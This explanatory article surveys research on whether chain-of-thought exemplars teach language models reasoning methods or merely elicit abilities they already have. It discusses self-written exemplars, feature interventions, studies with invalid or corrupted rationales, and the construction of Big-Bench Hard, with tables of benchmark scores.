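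On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 33.9% with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, 34.9% with five human-written exemplars and 37.3% with exemplars it wrote itself. On programming problems from Codeforces, it scored 9% with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, 11% with three human-written exemplars and 13% with its own. Its Codeforces score rose to 15% when it also wrote a short tutorial on the relevant algorithms. In one case it recalled an algorithm based on running products, which it had failed to use when told only to think step by step.

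The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting isn't necessarily something the exemplars taught. In these results, exemplars the model wrote itself added more to zero-shot performance than human-written ones did, and they can't have contained a method from outside the model. A model can have a method and not use it when asked only to think in steps, and a more specific cue can bring it out.

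The evidence is less clear for the older models. Text-davinci-003 scored 61% on GSM8K with exemplars it wrote itself, against 54% with five fixed human-written ones and 57% with human-written ones chosen to resemble each question. But for the text-davinci models, Yasunaga and colleagues included a demonstration of how to generate exemplars, so the prompts did contain worked material from a person. The weaker text-davinci-001 scored 9% with its own exemplars and 11% with human-written ones chosen the same way. Yasunaga and colleagues explain that a weak model can't write useful exemplars for problems it hasn't learned to solve.

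Their results also show how much a zero-shot baseline can vary between papers. They recorded 22% for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, while Kojima and colleagues recorded 40.7% for a model of the same name. Differences in prompt wording or answer extraction may explain the gap. With human exemplars, the two teams' scores were much closer, at 43% and 48.7%. Exemplars therefore appear to add 21 points in the first paper and 8 in the second.

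The self-written exemplars did not have to be right either. Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 replies that reached the correct answer and found irrelevant exemplars in 6 and wrong solutions in another 9. Among 50 replies that failed, the counts were 10 and 12. Good exemplars were more common in the successes, but with samples this small the difference could be chance. In 8 of the failures, the model had followed a relevant and correct exemplar too closely. The method had similar success on several tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

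### Switching reasoning on inside the network

A prompt affects a reply only by changing the activity inside the network. If the elicitation account is right, changing that activity directly might start the reasoning without any cue in the text. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tried this on six models.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activity in one layer into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions under two prompts without exemplars, one for an answer with no explanation and one for step-by-step reasoning. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two prompts as the model began its reply, then boosted each one separately to see which made the model more accurate.

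For the test itself, they used the prompt that demanded a bare answer and boosted the chosen features while the model produced its first token. If aₖ is the input to feature k, the boost replaces it with

aₖ + α · (average size of aₖ),

where α sets the strength. After the first token they left the model alone. One feature was enough for each LLaMA model, while the Qwen models needed five and the Gemma models ten. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on a BBH task that asks for the order of three objects.

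| Model | GSM8K: answer only | GSM8K: boosted | GSM8K: asked to reason | Ordering: answer only | Ordering: boosted | Ordering: asked to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 66.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 83.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
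| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 86.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

On GSM8K, a boost at a single token recovered most of the benefit of asking for reasoning, even though the prompt forbade explanations. The mechanism fits what Wang and Zhou found about first words. LLaMA-3.1-8B's most probable first tokens were normally ones such as "$" and "16", but after the boost the most probable was "Let". The boosted replies were also short, averaging 53 tokens for LLaMA-3.3-70B on GSM8K, compared with 268 when the prompt asked it to reason.

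He and colleagues checked whether the feature merely tracks the look of a worked solution. They told LLaMA-3.1-8B to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" but to do no calculation. The feature was even less active than under the answer-only prompt. They also subtracted the contribution of 25 features from Qwen3-4B while it reasoned. Its GSM8K score fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, though its replies stayed about as long. That suggests the features matter for getting the reasoning right as well as for starting it, but suppressing them throughout a reply could also have impaired the model more generally.

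The feature seems to mark whether a model starts to reason and has little to do with how well it reasons. In 200 GSM8K samples from LLaMA-3.1-8B, the feature's activity correlated weakly with the type of prompt (0.14) and almost not at all with correctness (−0.02 among the reasoned replies). This fits the elicitation account, in which a cue starts a process that already exists. But none of the prompts contained exemplars, so the experiment shows only that an internal change can replace a request for reasoning, not whether exemplars work through the same features.

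On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, neither boosting nor asking for reasoning helped much. He et al. take this as a sign that the questions depend little on multi-step reasoning, but their figures suggest another cause. When asked to reason, some models scored below 20% on these four-option questions, which is worse than guessing, and three of them averaged about 500 tokens with very little variation. A length limit probably cut off their replies before they reached an answer. In an additional test, a LLaMA model that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of reasoning wrote more than 3,500 tokens per question. Its GPQA score rose from 34.3% to 41.4% with boosting and to 42.9% when it was asked to reason.

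### Strong models that gain nothing from exemplars

These methods show that models can do without exemplars, but not whether exemplars still help once a model is reasoning. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, LLaMA3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma2 models and Ministral-8B, using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 5,000 from MATH. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, so only the exemplars varied.

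Cheng and colleagues found that the prompt without exemplars did best on GSM8K once they fixed a scoring script that misread boxed answers. In one case the model had boxed the correct answer, 6, and the script recorded 12. Before the fix, exemplars appeared to help, and accuracy fell to the level without exemplars as the researchers blanked out the questions, then the solutions and then the closing phrase. Someone who didn't know about the fault could easily have read that decline as proof that models learn from each part of an exemplar.

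The eight standard exemplars may have been a poor choice, so the team varied the number of exemplars and tried seven ways of selecting them from the training data, including by similarity, variety and number of reasoning steps. The prompt without exemplars still did as well or better in most configurations. A few selections beat it by about 0.2 points on GSM8K, a negligible difference, and nearly all of them did worse than it on MATH.

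The standard exemplars may have been too easy for models this capable, so Cheng and colleagues replaced the rationales with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Models generally did better with these exemplars than with the standard ones, and in some configurations slightly better than with no exemplars, as Qwen2.5-72B did on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max. But the gains were small and inconsistent, and the models did not learn to check their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

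In the last set of tests, the team added noise to the rationales by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings accuracy hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore exemplars and rely on the instruction. The noise tests are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because if exemplars don't help, noise has no benefit to remove. They do show that nonsense in the exemplars rarely lowered these models' accuracy much.

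Other evidence in the same paper counts against the claim that the models ignore exemplars. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of the errors were the same. With the exemplars, 92 answers went from wrong to right and 91 from right to wrong, which together is about one problem in seven. This shows that the exemplar text affected the model's reasoning, but not that the model used the solutions, because even an irrelevant change to a prompt can change a reply. The team also cites low attention to the exemplars in Qwen2.5-7B, which is weak evidence about what the model takes from them.

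Like LLaMA2-7B, the older Qwen-7B and the small LLaMA3.2-1B still did significantly better with exemplars under the repaired scoring. Size alone can't explain this, because Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than LLaMA2-7B but did best without exemplars. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen large amounts of worked reasoning in training, so they already have the patterns that older models had to take from the prompt. They compare this to how people rely on worked examples as novices and stop needing them as they gain expertise.

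That explanation is plausible. GSM8K and MATH test school arithmetic and competition mathematics, whose methods a recent model has seen many times. Even if exemplars can teach a model a procedure, we would expect them to add nothing on such problems, because the model already knows the methods. The main result is therefore evidence that strong models don't need exemplars for familiar mathematics, but it leaves open whether they could learn an unfamiliar method from them.

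### Which tasks benefit from written steps

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked at a much wider range of problems. They collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and answer-only prompts from 110 conference papers. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it. They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets without exemplars and found the same pattern.

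| Kind of task | Answer only (% correct) | Zero-shot chain of thought (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Informal reasoning about a text or situation | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Even on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering many school and university subjects, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came mostly from mathematics. As much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

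Sprague and colleagues then repeated the comparison with exemplars in both prompts. The gains were similar in size, and almost exactly the same datasets benefited. If exemplars taught models how to reason about new kinds of problems, we would expect adding them to make written reasoning help on more tasks. This happened on only one task, a puzzle about assigning people to jobs. Sprague and colleagues think the exemplars helped there because the puzzle's final step is complicated to describe and clearer in an example. The exemplars may have taught the models something in this case, or they may just have clarified the question.

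To find out why written steps help, the team separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem. A model then either gave the answer straight from its plan or worked through the plan in writing. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan, and only a minor part from having one. Passing the plan to a Python interpreter or another exact solver usually did better still. A model that writes a correct plan but gets the answer wrong already has a method and lacks a way to keep track of intermediate results. Any cue that gets it to write those results down can help it do so.

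### How much of an exemplar a model needs

A newer approach is to remove as much of an exemplar as possible while it still works. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) adapts a technique programmers use to isolate bugs. A program deletes a piece of the prompt, runs the model again, and keeps the deletion only if the output still matches. It repeats this with progressively smaller pieces until it can remove nothing more.

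They applied it to a 1,749-character prompt that shows how to turn requests for Python code into logical formulas. Each request becomes a list of labelled requirements (C1, C2 and so on) and a formula that joins them. Across six models and two randomness settings, the program could remove an average of 65.3% of the text. LLaMA-3.3-70B needed the least, and at one setting it still gave the required output with 87.3% of the prompt removed. Larger models generally needed less of the prompt, with clear exceptions such as Mistral-Small-24B, which needed more than LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model a third of its size.

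The program was most likely to keep the labels, requirements and formulas, and it most often deleted the notes explaining how one example related to the next. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that models depend more on an exemplar's structure than on its content.

The 65.3% figure doesn't carry over to chain-of-thought prompts in general. The examples had no rationales, and the team used the same two test inputs to shrink the prompt and to check the result, so a shortened prompt might fail on other requests. Unlike a word problem, the task also relied on the researchers' own conventions for labels and formula layout, which a model could hardly have produced from the request alone. Even the largest models needed some of the example, which suggests that they do take from a prompt what they can't supply themselves.

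Recent models, then, don't need to be taught to reason in steps. One sentence, a different first word or a boost to a single feature can start them reasoning, and on familiar mathematics worked examples then add little or nothing. But reasoning in steps helps only if the model has a procedure to apply. None of these experiments tested whether full worked solutions can teach a strong model a method it could not already use, which is the case the teaching account depends on.

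## What happens when the worked examples contain wrong reasoning

Wrong reasoning in the worked examples should do much more harm if a model learns its method from them than if it only takes them as a cue to reason in steps. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by giving models examples whose steps are false, out of order or unrelated to the problem. On familiar problems, the models often did nearly as well as they did with correct examples, which favours elicitation. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of mistake in the examples and on whether the model could have solved the problems without them.

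### Random labels

The method comes from tasks that involve no written reasoning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues gave language models 16 labelled examples of a task, such as sentences marked positive or negative, then replaced every label with a random one from the permitted set. They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, using two ways of computing an answer for each model. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

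Other changes to the examples usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. When the examples included only the texts or only the labels, models scored about the same as with no examples.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models must already have learned which labels go with which texts, such as "positive" with a favourable review. They wrote that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning a task means picking up that correspondence from the examples, but do if it includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. Unlike Reynolds and McDonell, they thought examples were still the clearest way to tell a model which task to do.

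Some losses were much larger than the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. Random labels are also a mild form of corruption. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right, so the examples contain no consistent wrong rule for a model to learn. Reversed labels do contain such a rule, and Min and colleagues cite later work in which they lowered accuracy substantially.

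### Equations, dots and late explanations

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* had already tested three altered prompts, although none contained wrong reasoning. Wei and colleagues replaced the rationale with just an equation, replaced it with a row of dots as long as the equation, or moved it after the answer. The table gives the accuracy of Google's LaMDA 137B on GSM8K, on an easier set of word problems called ASDiv, and on joining the last letters of two words.

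| What each exemplar shows | GSM8K | ASDiv | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 14.3 | 46.6 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 45.9 | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 39.4 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then rationale | 6.1 | 38.6 | 0.0 |

The dots gave the model extra tokens, and therefore extra computation, but no reasoning. They didn't help, so computation alone can't explain the benefit. On ASDiv, equations alone raised accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 6.5 for full rationales, but on GSM8K they didn't raise it at all. In one GSM8K-style problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second. Prompted for an equation only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation makes no sense for this problem, although it happens to equal the right answer, 9, and LaMDA miscalculated it. With full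 rationales, LaMDA worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half, then added the two halves to get 9.

Wei and colleagues put the rationale after the answer in each worked example to test whether rationales help by activating relevant knowledge. Accuracy stayed near that of answer-only prompts, and they concluded that step-by-step reasoning is useful "for reasons beyond just activating knowledge".

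That is true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show where the procedure comes from. When the rationales came after the answers, LaMDA still read the same solutions as in the ordinary prompt. On the last-letter task, those solutions give the whole method, yet LaMDA scored zero because it had to answer before it could write any steps. Both accounts predict this, since a model has to carry out a procedure whether it learned it from the prompt or already had it. To distinguish between the accounts, an experiment has to keep the rationale before the answer and make the reasoning wrong.

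### Eight wrong solutions

In 2022, Wang, Min and colleagues tested prompts with invalid reasoning on text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version that Kojima and colleagues had used. They began with the standard eight exemplars for GSM8K. In one, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and the question is how many are left after they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one says that the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, and that after they ate 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39 left. The final answer is still correct, but the rationale doesn't support it, and the 6 has no basis in the problem.

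One experiment used handwritten invalid rationales in all the exemplars for two datasets. It tested the model on 800 randomly chosen GSM8K questions and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each require linking several facts. In one Bamboogle exemplar, the question is who Dambar Shah's grandchild was, and the invalid rationale names the kingdom he ruled, then the kingdom's founder, then the founder's child.

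On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% when the examples gave only answers, 39.5% when they included invalid reasoning and 48.5% when they included valid reasoning. On Bamboogle, scored by word overlap with the correct answer, the figures were 20.6, 39.4 and 45.2. When the model reached the right answer after reading invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid, so it wasn't imitating the bad logic.

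Wang and colleagues summarise this as invalid reasoning achieving 80–90% of the performance of valid reasoning. The GSM8K figure is 39.5 / 48.5, or 81%, but both scores include the 15.4% that the model scored with no rationales. Above that baseline, valid rationales added 33.1 points and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% as much. On Bamboogle, invalid rationales achieved 87% of the score of valid ones and 76% of the gain.

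The team also compared the two prompts question by question. On 196 of the 800 GSM8K questions, only one prompt led to the right answer. It was the one with valid exemplars on 134 of these and the one with invalid exemplars on 62. Wang and colleagues took the 62 as further evidence that validity has no strong connection with the quality of the answers. But if the two prompts were equally good, each should account for about 98, with a standard deviation of 7, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million times. On Bamboogle, only one prompt led to the right answer on 20 questions. The valid exemplars did so on 14 of them, which could easily be luck.

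So the valid GSM8K prompt really was better than the invalid one, but validity may not account for all 9 points, because two sets of valid rationales can also produce different scores. When three of Wei's co-authors each wrote rationales for the same exemplars, LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. Comparing several sets of valid and invalid rationales by different writers would give a better estimate of the effect of validity.

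The 2022 experiment also didn't test a prompt that asked for reasoning without exemplars. Kojima and colleagues tested one on a model of the same name and got 40.7%, slightly more than Wang and colleagues got with eight invalid solutions. By that comparison, invalid exemplars worked no better than simply asking for reasoning, while valid ones added about 8 points. The comparison is rough because Yasunaga and colleagues recorded a much lower zero-shot score for this model.

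### What the model did copy

Wang and colleagues also put the steps of the rationales in the wrong order, or made them irrelevant to the question. An irrelevant rationale for the chocolate problem is about Patricia, who wants to donate some of her hair, and uses different numbers to arrive at 21. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the four models they tested. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had trained further, partly on arithmetic and factual questions with written reasoning.

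| Model | Answer only | Valid | Invalid | Disordered | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Irrelevant rationales made text-davinci-002 perform worse than no rationales did. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its replies and found that 15 were about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses. In effect, the exemplars had taught it to answer each question with the solution to a different one. When only the wording of the steps was out of order, 14 of 20 replies had the same fault. The model therefore picked up some things from the exemplars, including whether the steps should concern the question and how they should follow one another, but it didn't pick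 up the bad logic.

Part of the gap between invalid and irrelevant rationales may come from the final answers. The invalid rationale ends with the correct answer, 39, while the irrelevant one ends with 21. In another version, Wang and colleagues kept the original numbers and the correct answer but put them in a story about Patricia's hair. The result was 32.8%, so irrelevant wording lowers the score even when the answer is right.

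Flan-PaLM is the clearest case of elicitation in these results. It gained 42 points from valid rationales and slightly more from rationales about the wrong people and numbers. The latter can't have taught it how to solve the test problems. It had learned to solve such problems in training, and anything that looked like written reasoning was enough to elicit that ability.

### Mistakes that add up to a rule

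A wrong rationale can teach a wrong method only if it contains one, and Wang's invalid rationales don't. In the chocolate problem, the invalid steps compare two amounts and then subtract an unexplained 6. In another exemplar, 3 cars are in a car park and 2 more arrive, and the rationale multiplies 3 by 2 and subtracts 1. Each solution uses whatever operations happen to produce the known answer, so a model couldn't learn anything from them that applies to a new question. Its failure to follow them is therefore weaker evidence against teaching than it seems.

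In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) tested several kinds of mistakes, mainly on the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. They divided each exemplar into symbols (such as numbers, dates or players' names), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text, and changed one at a time. The wrong patterns included equations like 5 + 3 = 7 and the statement that two days after 2 February is 6 February.

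| Task | Answer only | Valid rationales | Wrong patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Working out dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 |

In the sports task, the model decides whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A valid rationale states the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and the answer is yes if they match. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh made the stated sport wrong, for example by changing basketball to soccer. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and they suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers. The mistake recurs across exemplars and affects the one comparison that decides the answer. By contrast, a GSM8K rationale with a false sum such as 5 + 3 = 7 still shows that the problem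 calls for addition.

Replacing the numbers in the GSM8K exemplars with Greek letters lowered accuracy only to 25.7%. Removing the equations lowered it to 21.5%, and keeping only the equations lowered it to 10.0%, about the same as with no rationale. The two researchers concluded that the steps mainly show the model what to include in its answer and may not teach it how to solve the task. Wang and colleagues objected that most of these altered rationales were still correct, because the questions had been changed to match. Swapping numbers for letters tests whether the values matter but leaves the reasoning unchanged.

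*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* reports another consistent error that models followed. Yang and colleagues kept the rationales for a coin-flip task correct but reversed every final answer. As the number of exemplars grew, the models, including one with only 8 billion parameters, began to reverse their own answers. Reversing an answer is a simple rule to learn when the answer can only be yes or no. On GSM8K, they replaced the answers with random numbers, which left no such rule to learn, and accuracy fell more gradually.

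### Right and wrong explanations side by side

If models can recognise bad reasoning, wrong rationales might even help, provided the prompt labels them as wrong. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by a wrong one. They made the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers and equations in the correct ones. In one correct explanation, a man who writes 12 pages a week writes 624 a year. In the wrong version, he writes 624 pages a week and 12 a year.

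Pairing correct explanations with wrong ones raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.2% to 79.0%, and on Bamboogle from 40.8% to 56.8%. With voting over many replies, the GSM8K gain was 15 points. Chia and colleagues suggest that the wrong explanations help by showing the model which mistakes to avoid, which ordinary exemplars don't do.

The details don't fit that explanation very well. In a preliminary test, all five kinds of wrong explanation helped. The kind with irrelevant wording, such as the story about Patricia's hair, scored highest on GSM8K, at 80.2%. Few models would make that mistake on a question about chocolates, so warning against it should help little. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt was also unusually weak. It scored 70.8% on ASDiv, against 75.8% for answer-only exemplars, and the contrastive prompt may have gained partly by fixing whatever was wrong with it. Exemplars with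 two correct explanations would have the same length and much of the same layout, so comparing them with the contrastive ones would show how much the wrong reasoning contributes.

*No Need for Explanations* (2025) uses more realistic mistakes, which better test whether a model can learn what to avoid. Its exemplars pair correct answers with wrong ones that older models, such as Llama 3 8B, gave to the same questions.

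### Tests on newer models

Later studies mostly confirm the 2022 result for short prompts. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma2, LLaMA3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with false rationales. For GSM8K, they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, and for date questions they moved the dates 30 days. The false rationales made little difference with four or five exemplars but roughly halved accuracy on both tasks with 40. Cheng and colleagues found that nonsense rationales rarely did much harm to Qwen2.5 models, but their prompts had at most eight exemplars.

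The drop at 40 exemplars shows that a model can tolerate a few bad examples without disregarding its prompt. But harm from false rationales doesn't show that true ones help. Yang and colleagues also found that models kept doing mathematics on GSM8K when the exemplars came from another task, such as the sports one, and that some of these prompts worked nearly as well as prompts made for GSM8K. Those rationales fit their own questions, unlike the irrelevant ones in Wang's experiment, which may be why Wang's hurt performance so much more.

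Models can also withstand errors while learning from their examples. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can infer a rule from many input-output pairs. The 15 models it tested were fairly robust when given 64 to 1,024 examples, of which between 1/64 and 3/4 had wrong answers. The models have to get the rule from the examples, so they can't have succeeded by ignoring them all. A good learner does, however, discount a few examples that don't fit the rest.

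Correct exemplars can also lower accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) adds irrelevant numbers to word-problem exemplars while keeping their solutions and answers. On the harder problems, this lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%, but the 13B version stayed at about 56%. These are 2023 models, and the result mainly shows that changing the exemplars can lower accuracy even when their reasoning is correct.

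The closest evidence on recent commercial models comes from errors placed in a partial solution to the test question itself. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the opening steps of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. In one case the given step was 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy with errors of this kind, and large models lost far less. A large model that recovers from such a step must be able to do the calculation itself, which helps explain why mistakes in a worked example for another problem would hardly affect it.

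Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a flaw that may affect many studies of this type. Garcia gave models a question with a complete solution and asked for the answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution, which included a sentence stating the answer, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 76 points. After Garcia removed that sentence and left the reasoning intact, the same corruption lowered the score by only 4 points. The 76-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the last reasoning steps matter most. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong stated answer, models with 3 to 7 billion weights mostly repeated the wrong answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1%.

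Garcia's models read a solution to the same question they had to answer, so the result may not apply to exemplars. It is still a reason to vary the steps and the stated answer separately, as Yang and colleagues did. Garcia also recommends first testing the model on the question alone. If the model can already solve the problem, answering correctly despite a corrupted solution doesn't show whether it would have used a good one.

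### Wrong steps in an unfamiliar calculation

A model that solves a problem correctly after reading only invalid solutions must have learned the valid steps in training. This inference applies only to problems the model could already solve. GSM8K needs school arithmetic, and a model might depend much more on the exemplars for a less familiar procedure.

*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9, where a sum carries when it reaches nine, so 6 + 7 is written as 14 instead of 13. Each of the three exemplars had correct steps and a correct answer. The researchers then inserted extra steps between the correct ones, either stray sums such as 5 + 9 = 14, which is wrong in base 9, or true but irrelevant facts such as the names of the oceans. At the highest setting, about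 6 of the 14 steps were insertions.

| Exemplars | Base-9 addition | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Most irrelevant facts | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| Most inaccurate steps | 6.0 | 28.3 |

Inaccurate steps in the worked examples sharply lowered GPT-3.5's score on base-9 addition, from 46.4% with clean examples to 6.0% with the most inaccurate ones, though the prompt still contained every correct step. Scores fell less on questions about family relationships, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is. Voting over several replies raised the base-9 score to 61.5% with clean examples but only to 7.5% with the most inaccurate ones, so the model was probably repeating the same kinds of mistake.

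We would expect this if a model relies more on its exemplars when it knows less about the task, but it doesn't prove that the exemplars teach a procedure. Irrelevant facts account for 20 of the 40 points lost in base 9, and they contain no wrong method. GPT-3.5 may simply have imitated the exemplars by inserting irrelevant sums, which would disrupt a calculation more easily than they would a chain of family relations. The main results also include no score without exemplars, so they don't show how much of the 46.4% came from the clean ones.

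Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of tasks was limited. They left out joining last letters because every step in that task has the same form, which gave them no separate wording or order to corrupt. Their experiment therefore does not cover tasks in which an exemplar lays out the complete method, where teaching is most plausible.

### Reading a score in view of what the model knew

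Wang and colleagues concluded that training had already made these models good at the tasks, and that the exemplars mainly served to elicit that skill. They thought this didn't diminish models' potential to learn reasoning from a prompt, but that the success of chain-of-thought prompting wasn't enough to show that models are good at it. They also saw a drawback in the models' robustness. A model that reads eight invalid solutions and then writes a valid one has, in a sense, failed to do what the prompt demonstrated. The same tendency could lead it to ignore unusual information that a user needs it to follow.

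Wang and colleagues concluded that measuring how well a model acquires new skills requires estimating how much it already knew about the task, and that benchmarks for this purpose should use tasks about which it knew less. One way to estimate prior knowledge is to search the training data, but developers often keep that private, and word counts are a poor measure of an abstract skill like reasoning. Wang and colleagues proposed corrupted exemplars as a rough alternative. The less these exemplars lower a model's performance, the more it presumably knew beforehand.

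By that measure, invalid exemplars kept 73% of the GSM8K gain for text-davinci-002, 76% for PaLM, 92% for text-davinci-003 and all of it for Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM should rank highest, since Google had trained it on such problems, but one model with known training is too little evidence to trust the scale. The result also depends on how the exemplars are corrupted. With irrelevant rationales, text-davinci-003 kept only about 3% of its gain, and it would be wrong to infer from this that the model had learned almost no arithmetic.

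## What Big-Bench Hard scores show

For several years, Big-Bench Hard (BBH) was the standard test of general reasoning in language models, and researchers usually ran it with worked exemplars. Models scored much higher with these exemplars than with answer-only prompting. On many BBH tasks the exemplars lay out a complete method, so the models could have learned it from the prompt. Many people instead concluded that the models already had the ability and that answer-only prompts had failed to elicit it.

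### How researchers built the benchmark

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of the more than 200 language tasks in BIG-Bench. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), Suzgun's team dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters, and tasks that weren't scored by multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

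Because of that last rule, BBH consists of tasks on which models did badly when asked for the answer alone. Prompts that get a model to write out steps therefore have more room to help on BBH than on tasks picked at random.

Researchers usually divide BBH into algorithmic tasks and language tasks. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, count 11 algorithmic tasks and 12 language tasks. The algorithmic tasks include closing a sequence of brackets, sorting words and keeping track of objects that people swap. The language tasks include detecting sarcasm and recommending films. The division is rough, since working out dates counts as a language task even though it needs arithmetic.

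Most Big-Bench Hard tasks have 250 questions, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists between 2 and 18 answer options per task. Guessing can earn a fair score because many tasks have few options. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, count eight tasks with two possible answers and five more with at most five. They also found shortcuts, including one in a task that asks which shape a series of drawing commands produces. The answer is a triangle whenever there are three line commands, so a model can be right without working out the shape.

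For each task, Suzgun and colleagues released three handwritten exemplars with rationales. The standard prompt puts all three before every question in the task.

### The procedure inside an exemplar

One of the Boolean exemplars asks for the value of "not ((not not True))". Its rationale opens with "Let's think step by step" and then gives the order of operations: brackets first, then "not", "and" and "or", in that order. It calls the whole expression Z and the part in brackets A, so that

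Z = not ((A)), where A = not not True.

It works out A as not (not True) = not False = True. Putting that value back gives Z = not True = False.

This is a procedure in the full sense, because anyone can evaluate any expression of this kind by repeatedly replacing bracketed parts with their values and following the order of operations. The exemplar omits only the meanings of "and" and "or", which a model trained on code has surely learned already.

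An exemplar for a language task can't do as much. In the film task, the model is given four films that the same people liked and has to pick a fifth from a list. A rationale can show that comparing the films helps, but it can't supply knowledge of the films in the next question.

Step-by-step prompts raise scores on Big-Bench Hard, but on the algorithmic tasks this could be because the examples in the prompt give the model a method to follow. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the gains on the benchmark led many researchers to conclude that such prompts bring out human-like reasoning in large models.

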